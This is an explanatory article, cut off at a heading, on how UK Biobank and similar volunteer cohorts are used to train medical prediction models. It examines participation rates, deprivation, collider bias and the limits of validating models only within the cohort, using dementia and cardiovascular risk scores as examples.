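# UK Biobank and similar volunteer cohorts as training data for medical AI: who is missing, how deprivation is measured, and who is served less well

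## How a volunteer cohort becomes training data for a medical model

In a biobank cohort, a large group of people give samples, measurements and access to their health records, and researchers follow them for years. UK Biobank, with about half a million participants, is among the most heavily used. Its founders wanted to study how genes and habits contribute to the diseases of middle and later life. Its data are now also used to train clinical prediction models, which use a person's current measurements to estimate, for example, their probability of developing dementia within the next ten years.

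People who volunteer for a cohort tend to be healthier and better off than those who don't, a pattern epidemiologists call healthy volunteer bias. In UK Biobank, they are also somewhat more often White than the population of the same age. Doctors who use a model trained on the cohort, however, will see all sorts of patients. How much this mismatch matters depends on where the data came from and what the developers did with them.

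### Half a million volunteers

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank posted invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with the National Health Service and lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres in England, Wales and Scotland. Of these, 503,317 (5.45%) agreed and came to a centre, according to *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017).

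At that first visit, participants answered long questionnaires, took cognitive tests on a touchscreen, and gave blood and urine. Staff also measured their grip strength and lung function. Laboratories have since identified genetic variants in the samples, and some participants have worn activity monitors or made repeat visits. By July 2025, staff had scanned the brains, hearts, abdomens, blood vessels, bones and joints of 100,000 participants, according to UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* (2025). A project announced in January 2025 will measure up to 5,400 proteins in the blood of the whole cohort.

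For a model builder, the most valuable addition is the link to national health records. It keeps adding hospital diagnoses, cancer registrations and deaths, the outcomes that a model learns to predict, with no further effort from participants. The one large gap is in general practitioners' data, which UK Biobank could already obtain from Scotland and Wales but not on a large scale from England, where thousands of separate practices control them. As of the 2025 report, it planned to open the English data to researchers in late 2026.

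Size matters because most diseases affect few people in the time a study can wait. About 2.3% of UK Biobank's participants have been diagnosed with dementia since they joined, which is more than 11,000 cases. A cohort of 10,000 with the same rate would have about 230. UK Biobank also records enough about each participant for a developer to test thousands of possible predictors on the same people. The first visits took place more than fifteen years ago, which is long enough for slow diseases to appear.

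The data are also comparatively easy to get. "Open access" here means that researchers from any country can apply. UK Biobank shares de-identified data only with approved researchers, for health research in the public interest. It charges students less and has a fund that covers the application fee for early-career researchers and those in lower-income countries. In 2026 UK Biobank apologised to participants for an incident involving their data and published recommendations from an Oversight Committee report on data security, so the access terms may have changed since.

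By 30 September 2025, more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries had worked on around 5,000 projects using UK Biobank data, and these projects had produced more than 18,000 papers. Models built on the data include Delphi-2M, which forecasts more than 1,000 diseases.

Other cohorts offer similar data. All of Us, in the United States, aims for at least a million participants and deliberately recruits groups that medical research has tended to leave out. FinnGen links genetic data from Finnish biobanks to Finland's national health registers. Our Future Health, a newer British cohort, is already about four times the size of UK Biobank. Its *New and enhanced data sets added to our researcher database* (2026) reports 2,021,810 volunteers with questionnaire answers on 4 June 2026.

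### From 32,612 columns to 38 predictors

Before using any data, a developer should decide which people the model is for, known as its target population. If a general practice wants to screen its 3,000 patients over 60, those patients are the target population, whatever cohort the model was trained on. A cohort also has a target population. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) defines UK Biobank's as everyone who received an invitation. That group does not represent all of Britain, because the assessment centres were mostly in towns and cities and large parts of the country were out of range.

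A dementia risk score developed at Istanbul Technical University is a good example of the remaining steps, because Kavaklı and Tek (2026) document nearly every decision in *ITU-DESC*. UK Biobank's access fund paid their application costs. They intend the score for researchers who work with cohort data and rule out autonomous clinical use. They do not specify which patients it might eventually be used for.

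The study began with 501,936 participants and excluded 230 who already had dementia and 1,296 with no follow-up. The remaining 500,410 had a median of 16.6 years of follow-up in their records.

The outcome to be predicted, or label, was a dementia diagnosis according to UK Biobank's algorithm, which combines participants' reports with diagnosis codes. By this definition, 756 people were diagnosed within five years of their first visit, 4,223 within ten years, and 11,380 by the end of follow-up. Kavaklı and Tek trained on the outcome at the end of follow-up and tested on all three time horizons. Because the label records diagnoses rather than the disease itself, someone whose dementia no doctor ever recorded counts as a non-case. The 49,366 people who died without a dementia diagnosis also count as non-cases.

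The candidate predictors started as 32,612 columns of data. The developers kept only values from the first visit and removed anything that might reveal the outcome, such as hospital records that could contain the dementia diagnosis. They also dropped air pollution, green space and other exposures that UK Biobank derives from a participant's address, reasoning that people move. After some recoding, 7,977 candidates remained.

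A random split had already put 450,369 participants, or 90%, into a development group and held out the other 50,041 for testing. A flexible model can memorise quirks of its training examples that will never recur, so a fair test needs people whose data were not used to build it.

The selection program compared each candidate variable with shuffled copies of the variables, which carry no information, and kept those that were reliably more useful than the copies. The developers ran the selection ten times and kept the 38 predictors selected in at least eight runs. They then trained the final model, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones.

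The ten runs differed because of how the developers treated missing values. Only 49.4% of participants had a recorded value for all 38 predictors. The rest were on average older, less educated and from more deprived areas, and more of them went on to develop dementia (2.77%, against 1.76% of those with complete data). A model could therefore use a missing value as a sign of higher risk, which would help within UK Biobank but might fail wherever measurement practices differ. To prevent this, Kavaklı and Tek filled each missing value with one drawn at random from the other participants' answers, with new draws for each run. They could estimate the benefit of using missing values as a predictor from another UK Biobank model, UKB-DRP, which did slightly better with information about which values were missing than without it.

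A random value that fills a blank gives no information about the participant, and people with blanks are on average more deprived. The score therefore probably relies on worse information for deprived participants than for better-off ones. The published results do not show how large this difference is, because they do not separate the two groups.

The number of vehicles in the household was the only one of the usual social variables on the final list. Some 3.7% of participants in households with no vehicle later had a dementia diagnosis, compared with 1.7% in households with two, though age must explain part of that difference. Household income was kept in five of the ten runs, too few to be included. Education, ethnicity and the Townsend index, a deprivation score for small areas, were kept in none, and it is unclear from the article whether the Townsend index was a candidate. Kavaklı and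 Tek did adjust for it in their analysis of missing values.

Leaving these variables out does not make the score socially neutral. Television hours, time spent driving and years of mobile phone use are among the 38, and each could carry some information about a person's circumstances. Sex was not retained in any of the ten runs either, and the developers explain that other predictors already carry the information it would add. The same could be true of education or deprivation.

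### Three ways to score a prediction

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people correctly by risk, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). If people who develop the disease are randomly paired with people who do not, a model with an AUC of 0.85 gives the higher risk to the person who develops it in about 85 of every 100 pairs. Guessing would do so in about 50. ITU-DESC reached an AUC of 0.853 on the held-out group.

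Age alone gave an AUC of 0.799, so the other 37 predictors together added about 0.05. Ranking people by risk is fairly easy in a cohort whose members joined between the ages of 40 and 69, because hardly any of the youngest have dementia yet. In a clinic that saw only people in their late sixties, age would be much less useful for ranking patients, and the AUC would probably be lower even with the same model.

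A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people fall ill. If 1,000 people each receive a risk of 5%, about 50 of them should fall ill. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the patients in the same order, but a doctor who treats everyone above 5% would then treat many more people. ITU-DESC's predictions closely matched outcomes in the tenth of the test group with the highest scores, where the average predicted ten-year risk was 4.65% and 4.64% received a diagnosis. But the developers had fitted the final conversion from raw score to probability on the development group, which came from the same pool of volunteers, so close agreement was to be expected. It gives little assurance that the predictions would be accurate in a population where dementia is more common.

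Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the model flags, and it depends on the threshold for flagging. Kavaklı and Tek do not propose a threshold, but their counts for each tenth of the test group make it possible to test one. If a clinic flagged the 5,004 people in the top tenth by predicted risk, it would flag 232 of the 421 participants diagnosed with dementia within ten years, a sensitivity of 55%. The other 4,772 flagged people had no diagnosis by then. Flagging the top fifth would raise the sensitivity to 73% and roughly double the number of false alarms. An AUC of 0.85 sounds better than either result, as is normal for a rare disease.

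### Testing inside the cohort and outside it

All of these figures come from internal validation, which means testing a model on people from the same source as its training data. For example, researchers might train a model on 900 members of a cohort of 1,000 and test it on the other 100. External validation tests the finished model on people from a different source, such as 500 patients at a hospital that had no part in its development.

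Holding people out for testing, even as many as 50,041, protects against memorising but doesn't correct for who joined the cohort, because **a test group drawn at random from volunteers is as skewed as the volunteers are**. In ITU-DESC, 94.08% of both the development group and the test group is White. The developers would have rejected any split in which the share of an ethnic category differed by more than two percentage points between the groups. That was sensible for their purpose, but it also means the test had almost no chance of revealing whether the score works badly for the sort of person who ignored the invitation to join.

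The test group includes only 775 Black participants. At the cohort's average rate, about 18 of them would have a dementia diagnosis by the end of follow-up, far too few to establish whether the score ranks Black people as accurately as it ranks everyone else. Kavaklı and Tek report no results by ethnicity or deprivation.

The comparison with older scores has a related weakness. In the held-out group, the AUC was 0.841 for UKB-DRP and 0.825 for UKBDRS, both of which other teams had developed with UK Biobank data. It was 0.789 for the Dementia Risk Score, whose developers had used routine records from general practice. The UK Biobank models may be better, but they were also tested on the cohort they were developed in, and a comparison made entirely within UK Biobank cannot separate the two explanations. Kavaklı and Tek cite work by Stubs and colleagues in HUNT, a Norwegian cohort, where several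 established dementia scores developed elsewhere predicted dementia or cognitive decline no better than age and education alone. ITU-DESC has not yet been tested in another cohort, and its developers say that it needs to be.

One such test involved HealthFormer, a model with the same basic design as large language models. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, trained it on more than 15,000 members of another cohort, the Human Phenotype Project, and then applied it unchanged to four outside groups. The median correlation between predicted and actual measurements was 0.52 in UK Biobank, 0.45 in the American Framingham Heart Study, 0.39 in a United States national health survey and 0.70 in a small Israeli nutrition trial. The groups differed in the measurements available as well as in their members.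 The model shared 74 types of measurement with UK Biobank and only 8 with Framingham, so the four figures do not describe the same task.

For HealthFormer's disease predictions, however, Lutsker and colleagues fitted a new risk model to the network's internal summaries of UK Biobank participants. They tested it by cross-validation, in which each part of the cohort takes a turn as the held-out group. The risk model improved on age, sex and body mass index for 27 of 30 diseases and causes of death. This is again internal validation, because both the fitting and the testing used UK Biobank volunteers, even though the underlying network came from elsewhere.

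## Who joined UK Biobank and who did not

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer, defines representativeness as the degree to which a sample reflects "a specified population with respect to relevant characteristics". UK Biobank's ethnic make-up is a good example of why both the population and the characteristics need to be specified.

In UK Biobank, 94.6% of participants are White. Fry and colleagues found almost the same proportion, 94.5%, among people aged 40 to 69 in the 2001 census for England, Wales and Scotland. The proportion was 91.3% in the 2011 census, the first after recruitment ended, and 88.8% when van Alten and colleagues narrowed that census to the ages and areas from which UK Biobank had invited people. Depending on the comparison, the cohort's share of White participants is about right, somewhat too high or clearly too high. A description of UK Biobank as "broadly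 representative by ethnicity" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the comparison population.

Another definition, from Rudolph and colleagues, calls a sample representative if its results generalise to the target population. Model developers ultimately want this, but *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* objects that the definition gives researchers little help in working out whether the results will generalise. Researchers can at least compare a sample's characteristics with a census, though a good match on age and ethnicity doesn't guarantee that a model will work.

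### Share, number and resemblance

People can easily confuse a group's share of a sample, the number of its members in the sample, and how closely those members resemble the ones who didn't join.

UK Biobank has 236 Bangladeshi participants, about 0.05% of the cohort, compared with 0.33% of people of the same age in the 2011 census. A cohort of the same size that matched the census would have about 1,640, and at UK Biobank's average rate fewer than 40 of them would have a dementia diagnosis by now. To test a dementia model on this group, UK Biobank would have needed to recruit far more Bangladeshi participants than their share of the population.

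Fry and colleagues defend UK Biobank with the same argument, writing that to study how ethnicity relates to disease, it is better to recruit large numbers of people from different backgrounds than a representative sample that is mostly White. A large enough cohort can include many people from each background even if its participants are not representative of the population. Our Future Health, for example, has more than 40,000 Asian participants aged 18 to 39, according to *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*, although younger adults and people who are not White are still under-represented in it.

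Recruiting more people does not by itself make a cohort more representative. If the people who join from some group are unusually healthy for that group, adding another 10,000 like them will make an estimate more precise but no more accurate for the rest of the group. In *The limitations of large-scale volunteer databases to address inequalities and global challenges*, Brayne and Moffitt dispute, for similar reasons, the assumption that size makes findings generalisable. Van Alten and colleagues accept that a cohort may recruit extra people from neglected groups, provided that those recruits are representative of their own group.

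The people who join also sometimes differ from the rest of their group in an unexpected direction. Smokers are under-represented in UK Biobank. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% smoked, compared with 22% in the Health Survey for England, a national survey. But 46% of the UK Biobank smokers in this group smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 41% of those in the survey. A researcher who gave every smoker the same extra weight to correct the shortfall would get the right share of smokers but too many heavy smokers.

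### Before anyone opened the letter

UK Biobank's age limit excluded some people before anyone could accept or refuse an invitation. Invitations stopped at age 69, so even the oldest participants, now in their late eighties, gave their first blood samples and questionnaire answers at around 70 or younger. A model built on those first visits has no data from 80-year-olds, which is a problem for diseases such as dementia that mostly appear after that age. Brayne and Moffitt count the absence of early and late life among the main weaknesses of volunteer databases for research on ageing.

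UK Biobank's catchment areas were mostly urban, so the people it invited were more ethnically diverse than Britain as a whole. About 11.2% of people in the eligible areas were not White, compared with 8.7% nationally. Among those who volunteered, the figure was only 5.4%. Comparing participants with the whole country therefore understates how strongly volunteering selected by ethnicity.

Postal invitations also depended on a current address. The 2026 review *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* notes that barriers to participation may exclude people who are homeless, severely ill or living in institutions. It is hard to tell how many of them UK Biobank missed. The 2001 census counted 49,877 people aged 50 to 64 living in communal establishments in England and Wales, about 0.5% of that age group, but UK Biobank's questionnaire did not offer living in a communal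 establishment as an answer.

### One in eighteen

Overall, 5.45% of those invited took part, or about one person in eighteen. UK Biobank kept limited information on people who did not respond, which allowed Fry and colleagues to compare participation rates across groups. The rate was 6.4% for women and 5.1% for men. It was about 9% among people aged 60 or over but only 3% among those aged 40 to 44. South West England had the highest regional rate (9.6%) and West Scotland the lowest (4.3%). London's rate was also low, at 4.7%.

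In the least deprived areas, 8.3% of people invited to join UK Biobank took part, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived areas. The cohort includes 82,309 participants from the most deprived areas. It would include roughly 220,000 if people there had joined at the same rate as those in the least deprived areas.

Those who joined were also much less likely to die in the following years. Fry and colleagues tracked deaths for an average of 6.8 years and compared the rates with those for England and Wales in 2012. At ages 70 to 74, mortality from all causes was 46.2% lower among the men in UK Biobank and 55.5% lower among the women. (New cancers were also less common, but by a much smaller margin.)

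Part of this gap may be temporary. People who were already gravely ill probably did not join, which would lower the death rate in the first years after recruitment. Hardly anyone over 69 joined, so the participants who died at 70 to 74 did so within about nine years of their first visit. The death rate should move closer to the national one as this early effect fades, but Fry and colleagues left open whether it would.

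The comparisons of existing illness need more caution. Among men aged 45 to 54, 4.6% of participants reported a cardiovascular disease, against 10.9% in the Health Survey for England. But that category includes heart murmurs and irregular heart rhythms, which people may or may not mention depending on how an interviewer asks. For heart attack and angina alone, the volunteers were still healthier, but the gap was much smaller (2.8% against 3.6%).

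A census is a better comparison for UK Biobank than a survey, because survey respondents are also volunteers. About 95% of people responded to the 2011 census. Van Alten and colleagues took a random 5% sample of census records and kept the 687,491 that matched UK Biobank's ages and catchment areas. They compared these with 491,268 UK Biobank participants, after excluding about 2% of the cohort because of problems with the data. They did this mainly to calculate weights that correct for volunteering.

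| Characteristic | UK Biobank | 2011 census, same ages and areas |
|---|---|---|
| Reports poor health | 4.4% | 9.3% |
| Unable to work through illness or disability | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| Unemployed | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Owns home, with or without a mortgage | 89.9% | 73.6% |
| Degree or equivalent | 33.6% | 27.8% |
| White | 94.6% | 88.8% |
| Lives alone | 18.5% | 18.1% |

People in poor health, unemployed people and people from ethnic minorities were about half as common in UK Biobank as in the population it invited, and people who did not own their home were less than half as common. The difference in health is more striking because participants were on average 3.5 years older than the people in the census sample, and so would be expected to have worse health. The gap in unemployment is probably a little exaggerated, since many participants answered before the 2008 recession raised unemployment.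 The proportion of people living alone was almost the same in UK Biobank as in the invited population.

### Who came back

Much of the data that interests AI developers comes from a smaller group of participants who agreed to later requests to do more. They had already volunteered once to join, so each request added another round of self-selection.

In 2019 UK Biobank invited about 330,000 participants with email addresses to fill in a questionnaire on chronic pain, and 167,199 (about 51%) did. In *Health-related quality of life in the UK Biobank Experience of Pain*, Armfield, Farrell and colleagues (2025) compared them with the other 335,212 members of the cohort, some of whom had ignored the questionnaire and others had never received it. Of those who answered, 45.1% had a degree, compared with 25.6% of the rest. They were also less likely to live in the most deprived areas (12.4% compared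 with 18.4%) and fewer of them smoked when they joined (7.1% compared with 12.3%). By their counts, about 34% of the cohort's White participants and about 15% of its Black participants completed the questionnaire.

The follow-up respondents were better educated and better off than the whole cohort, but they did not report better health in every respect than people of the same age in the Health Survey for England. Those over 74 reported a better overall quality of life. Among women aged 45 to 54, however, 58% reported some pain or discomfort, compared with 36% in the survey, and men of that age showed a similar gap. People in pain may have been keener to answer questions about it. Differences between the questionnaires could also explain part of the gap, because UK Biobank's let people report "slight" problems, while the survey's went straight from none to some.

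Invitations to wear an activity monitor again went only to participants who had given a valid email address at their first visit, 47.1% of the cohort according to *Driving status, travel modes and accelerometer-assessed physical activity*. *Accelerometer-derived real-world sleep stages and risk of incident diseases* reports that 103,611 of the 236,519 people invited returned usable data.

Sources disagree about how much people who took part in UK Biobank's optional components differ from those who did not. *Genetic predictors of participation in optional components of UK Biobank* reports that those who took part in components including activity monitoring and a mental health questionnaire were less deprived, leaner, more likely never to have smoked and less likely to have type 2 diabetes. *Association of accelerometer-derived circadian abnormalities and genetic risk*, citing earlier work,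 describes people who accepted an activity monitor as similar to those who declined one. The choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement. Both of these groups had email addresses, so comparing them leaves out everyone who did not take part because they lacked one. The measured differences seem better evidence than a general statement of similarity.

Scanning is the most demanding part of UK Biobank for participants. Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues (2020) report in *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* that, up to early 2020, 31% of those invited expressed interest. Staff then asked about metal implants, past surgery and claustrophobia, and 71% of the interested people were eligible and booked an appointment. Of these, 97% attended, which works out to about 21% of those invited. People who could not lie still, hold their breath or hear instructions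 could not complete the scans. Illness, including the kind a developer might want a model to find, can therefore directly keep people out of the imaging data.

UK Biobank passed 100,000 scans in 2025 and has kept inviting participants since. It expects to finish repeat scans of 60,000 participants in 2029. The first 100,000 people scanned are about 1.1% of those originally invited by letter.

Lyall, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank*, examined roughly the first half of this group, the 47,920 people scanned by January 2021. At their first visit, years before the scan, these people were on average 1.5 years younger than the rest of the cohort, lived in less deprived areas and scored higher on a reasoning test. Lyall and colleagues call the differences small to moderate. That is fair for deprivation and body mass index, but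 the statistic they use for yes-or-no characteristics stays close to zero when a condition is rare, even if one group has it far more often. The gap looks much bigger when the results are expressed as odds. The people who were later scanned had about half the odds of already having diabetes, and the same was true of coronary heart disease.

This selection also changed some of the relationships in the data. Participants with coronary heart disease tended to have slower reactions, but the link was only about a third as strong among people who were later scanned as among everyone else. A researcher who studied only the imaging group could easily conclude that heart disease hardly matters for reaction time.

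The second 50,000 people scanned may differ somewhat from the first. UK Biobank did not send imaging invitations by post until early 2020, when it had already scanned more than 45,000 people, so nearly everyone in Lyall and colleagues' group had responded to an email. Letters could make the second group more representative by reaching participants who had no email address. But anyone scanned in 2025 had to be alive and fit enough to attend at least fifteen years after joining, which would make the group less representative.

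### A volunteer from a very deprived area

UK Biobank has 82,309 participants from very deprived areas, more than enough for most tests of whether a model works for people there. But only about 31 of every 1,000 people invited from those areas took part. The Townsend score cannot show whether they differ from neighbours who did not, because it describes the area and is the same for everyone in it, whatever their own circumstances.

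Many participants from the most deprived areas seem not to be badly off. Only about 50,000 people in the whole cohort do not own their home, so even if all of them lived in those areas, more than a third of the participants there would still be home owners. The real proportion is surely higher, because plenty of tenants live elsewhere. Yet low home ownership is part of what gives an area a high Townsend score.

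*Associations between multimorbidity and adverse health outcomes in UK Biobank* (Hanlon, Jani and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence on health. It used general practice records to compare 211,597 participants with 852,055 people of similar age in Wales. The Welsh group did not have to volunteer, and 33.0% of them had two or more long-term conditions, against 26.9% of the UK Biobank participants. Adjusting for age, sex and Townsend score narrowed the gap but did not close it. After the same adjustment, participants also had a lower risk of death than Welsh patients with the same number of conditions.

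The comparison covers only Wales, and the records did not show how severe each person's conditions were. The adjustment also averages over all levels of deprivation, so it does not give the size of the gap in the most deprived areas. The gap could be larger there, since such a small fraction of people took part, but that is a guess.

Still, the participants were healthier than people of the same age, sex and area deprivation, which are the characteristics a developer is most likely to check. A model's good performance on the 31 volunteers is therefore weak evidence that it would work well for the other 969. To find out, a developer would need records like the Welsh ones, which cover people whether or not they volunteered.

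## When a non-representative sample misleads a model

Fry and colleagues measured many of the differences between UK Biobank's volunteers and the general population, but wrote that the cohort's lack of representativeness "should not be regarded as a limitation" for its main purpose, studying how exposures (anything from smoking to a gene variant) relate to disease. Whether the same is true for a prediction model trained on the cohort depends on how the model is used. A skewed sample may do little harm to a model's ranking of patients by risk but still make its estimates of each patient's risk badly wrong.

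### The case against representative samples

Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, accept that opinion polls may need a representative sample, and that public-health work may too. They deny that a scientific study should aim for one. Immunologists who experiment on hamsters, they point out, do not look for typical hamsters and in fact choose very untypical ones. (UK Biobank funded Gallacher, as the article discloses.)

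They begin by arguing that biology, like physics, aims for general statements about nature, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A representative sample gives a particular statement, such as how many people in Leeds smoked in 2008. The health service in Leeds needs that figure, but it does not explain how cancer starts.

To reach a general statement, researchers have to compare smokers with non-smokers who are otherwise similar, or account for the differences, so that smoking is the only plausible reason for a gap in lung cancer rates. Epidemiologists call this internal validity. The main threat to it is confounding, where some other difference between the groups produces the gap, and sampling the population at random does not remove confounding.

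The argument's next premise is that a cause validly established in one group will usually work the same way in others. Elwood (2013) gives everyday examples in *On representativeness*, a commentary published with the article. Doctors choose treatments based on trials that finished years ago, often in other countries, and geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to humans.

Fry and colleagues argue that UK Biobank allows fair comparisons because it is large and its participants have a wide range of exposures. Researchers can compare smokers with non-smokers in a cohort that has plenty of both, even if the proportions differ from those in the population. Fry and colleagues conclude that associations found in UK Biobank generalise to other populations, and Elwood had already used the cohort to illustrate the same point.

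Much of this argument is right, and its supporters acknowledge its limits. Elwood calls representativeness "critical" when a study measures how often something happens, and Fry and colleagues say UK Biobank is unsuitable for estimating how common diseases are in the population. A ten-year risk of 12% is also an estimate of how often something happens, because it means that about 12 of 100 people like this patient will fall ill within ten years. The argument therefore doesn't support that number, even if every step is correct.

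### How volunteering can create an association

The most doubtful step is assuming that comparisons among volunteers are fair, because joining can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated characteristics. Suppose a cohort invites 10,000 people, half of them with a degree, and 10% of each half are in poor health.

| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Invited and in poor health | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
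| Healthy people who join | 450 of 4,500 (10%) | 180 of 4,500 (4%) |
| People in poor health who join | 40 of 500 (8%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Participants in poor health | 40 of 490 (8.2%) | 5 of 185 (2.7%) |

Graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be in poor health among the people invited, but among those who took part, graduates seem to be three times as likely to be. Every answer in the data is true, and the link comes entirely from who joined. Of the people in poor health who would otherwise have joined, their health deterred a fifth of the graduates and three quarters of the non-graduates, so the cohort contains few non-graduates in poor health.

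A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Here, education and health both influence participation, so analysing only the participants can produce a false link between education and health, known as collider bias.

A false link appears only when poor health deters one group more strongly than the other, not whenever education and health both affect joining. If poor health had put off only a fifth of the non-graduates as well, 3.2% of non-graduates in poor health would have joined, and 8.2% of participants in both groups would be in poor health. The cohort would understate how common poor health is but would correctly show no connection with education. If poor health had deterred the graduates more, the participants would show the opposite link. Van Alten and colleagues stress that the direction of the bias is not known in advance, since it depends on what drives participation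 and how those factors relate to the exposure and the disease.

Something like this seems to have happened in UK Biobank with age and health. In van Alten and colleagues' matched census sample, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than those born later to report poor health (95% interval 4.8 to 5.1). Among UK Biobank participants, the older group was about half a percentage point less likely to report it (0.4 to 0.7). Both intervals are narrow, so chance cannot explain the reversal.

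In this example, if younger people in poor health joined at 60% of the rate of healthy younger people, then older people in poor health must have joined at only about 30% of the rate of healthy older people. This large difference is plausible, because poor health at 65 may more often mean an illness that makes it hard to manage a long appointment in another town.

Van Alten and colleagues compared 21 associations in UK Biobank with the same associations in the census, and all 21 differed. Most had the same direction in both. In the census, for example, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, while among UK Biobank's participants the gap was about 30 points. People too ill to work were presumably among the least likely to take part.

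UK Biobank is vulnerable to collider bias because people's age, work and health when they were invited strongly affected whether they volunteered. A dementia diagnosis ten years later could not have affected that decision, but its causes and early signs could have. Someone whose memory was already failing, for example, may have ignored or lost the invitation letter. A model that predicts future disease is therefore less exposed to this bias than a comparison of two things measured at the first visit, but it can still be affected.

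A non-representative sample can also distort genetic associations, even though genes are fixed long before anyone volunteers. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* gives the example of gene variants that raise the risk of type 2 diabetes. In UK Biobank, the association between these variants and body mass index changes depending on whether the sample contains unusually many or unusually few people with diabetes. A high body mass index also raises the risk of diabetes, so among people with diabetes, those without the risk variants tend to be heavier, because something else must have caused their disease. The variants can then look as if they keep people thin.

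The same review states Fry and colleagues' claim more carefully, saying that associations within a volunteer sample may remain valid provided that selection is independent of the relationship between gene and outcome after adjustment for measured covariates. The condition is reasonable, but UK Biobank's data alone cannot show that it holds, because people's decisions to join may also have depended on factors nobody recorded.

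### Known associations mostly survive

Defenders of the cohort can reply that it reproduces well-known associations. Fry and colleagues cite early UK Biobank papers in which smoking, poor self-rated health, heart disease, stroke and diabetes predicted death much as expected. If volunteering distorted associations in general, it should have distorted these too.

Van Alten and colleagues found some further evidence that supports the defenders. They estimated how several lifestyle factors relate to death, first in the unweighted cohort and then with weights that count participants more if people like them rarely joined. Most of the associations changed little, as Stamatakis and colleagues had found earlier with weights from a different source.

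Physical inactivity was an exception. In the raw data, people who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of people who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, the ratio was 2.03. If the weighted figure is closer to the truth, a model trained on the raw cohort would greatly underestimate the risk associated with inactivity. The weights can correct only for characteristics that the census also recorded. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, notes that Schoeler and colleagues also found that weighting substantially changed the results of genetic analyses of social and behavioural traits.

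So the defenders are right about many associations, especially strong ones. Smoking raises the risk of death so much that a moderate bias could not hide it. But replication is reassuring only where researchers already know roughly what the answer should be. The dementia score ITU-DESC uses 38 predictors chosen from 7,977 candidates, and most of these candidates have no established result to compare with. Many of their associations with dementia will also be weak, and a moderate bias can create a weak association or wipe one out.

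### Associations that are right but don't carry over

A fair comparison among volunteers can still give the wrong answer for other people when the size of an effect differs between groups (which epidemiologists call effect modification) and the cohort contains those groups in the wrong proportions.

Suppose physical inactivity raises the ten-year risk of a heart attack by 2 percentage points among home owners and by 6 points among everyone else. About 90% of UK Biobank's participants own their home, so the average effect in the cohort would be 2.4 points. In the population it invited, about 74% own their home, so the average would be about 3 points. The cohort's average would be too low for that population, even though the link between inactivity and heart attacks is real and the estimate for each group is correct.

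Stang and Jöckel objected to the original article on the grounds that effects vary between subgroups. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher rejected this objection in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* (2014). A good argument for their side, which Fry and colleagues also made about ethnicity, is that comparing groups requires plenty of people in each. Once the figures for the two groups, 2 and 6, are known, anyone can calculate the average for a population with any share of home owners.

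Recalculating the average effect for a target population works only if researchers have recorded whatever changes the effect. If the effect differs because of damp housing or shift work, and the cohort has no good measure of it, they cannot make that adjustment. Chiolero argues that researchers should worry less about whether a sample is representative and more about transportability, which is how far a particular finding applies to a specific target population. A random sample of Britain would not guarantee that a result applies in Switzerland. An unrepresentative sample may be good enough if researchers have measured the characteristics that alter the effect and know how common they are in the target population.

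This is fairly good news for model builders, because many machine-learning models can learn that a predictor matters more for some people than for others without anyone specifying it. But they need enough examples, and those examples must resemble the people they represent. The genetics review reports that UK Biobank's participants with schizophrenia have milder symptoms, better outcomes and lower genetic risk scores than people with the disease usually have. A model trained on these participants would learn about mild schizophrenia, even if there were many more of them.

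### Ranking people by risk

Some uses of a model only require it to rank people correctly. A clinic with 200 scan appointments might offer them to the 200 patients with the highest predicted risk, and it would not matter whether the model put their risk at 8% or 12%.

If every volunteer had two thirds of the risk of a similar person who didn't join, a model trained on them would predict risks that were a third too low but still rank people correctly. The ranking can go wrong when the shortfall varies between groups. Suppose a woman from a deprived area has a true risk of 12% and a better-off woman has a true risk of 9%. If volunteers from deprived areas are much healthier than their neighbours, while better-off volunteers are typical of theirs, the model might predict 8% for the first woman and 9% for the second. If the model were used to decide who gets a scan, the wrong woman would be given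 priority. The model could still rank people perfectly within each type of area, so checking the AUC separately in deprived and affluent areas would not reveal the problem.

An AUC measured in UK Biobank is also easy to misread. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested three scores that doctors use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, mainly heart attacks and strokes: QRISK3, which British guidelines recommend; SCORE2, from the European Society of Cardiology; and PREVENT, from the American Heart Association. The main analysis included the 302,670 UK Biobank participants who were eligible for all three scores and had complete data.

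The scores ranked people about equally well, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.75 for women and between 0.68 and 0.69 for men. Each score has its own definition of cardiovascular disease, and these ranges held when Kastrati and colleagues tested every score on every definition. QRISK3 had the highest AUC throughout.

QRISK3's developers, however, had reported 0.880 for women and 0.858 for men on a closely related measure. UK Biobank's narrower age range would lower the AUC by itself. The women in QRISK3's development data were about 42 years old on average, and the data covered many adults too young to be in UK Biobank. Volunteering also made UK Biobank participants more alike in other ways. In van Alten and colleagues' comparison, they varied less than the census population in health, education and number of cars, as well as in age. The lower AUC in UK Biobank therefore doesn't show that the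 score ranks people badly outside the data it came from.

### When 12% looks like 8%

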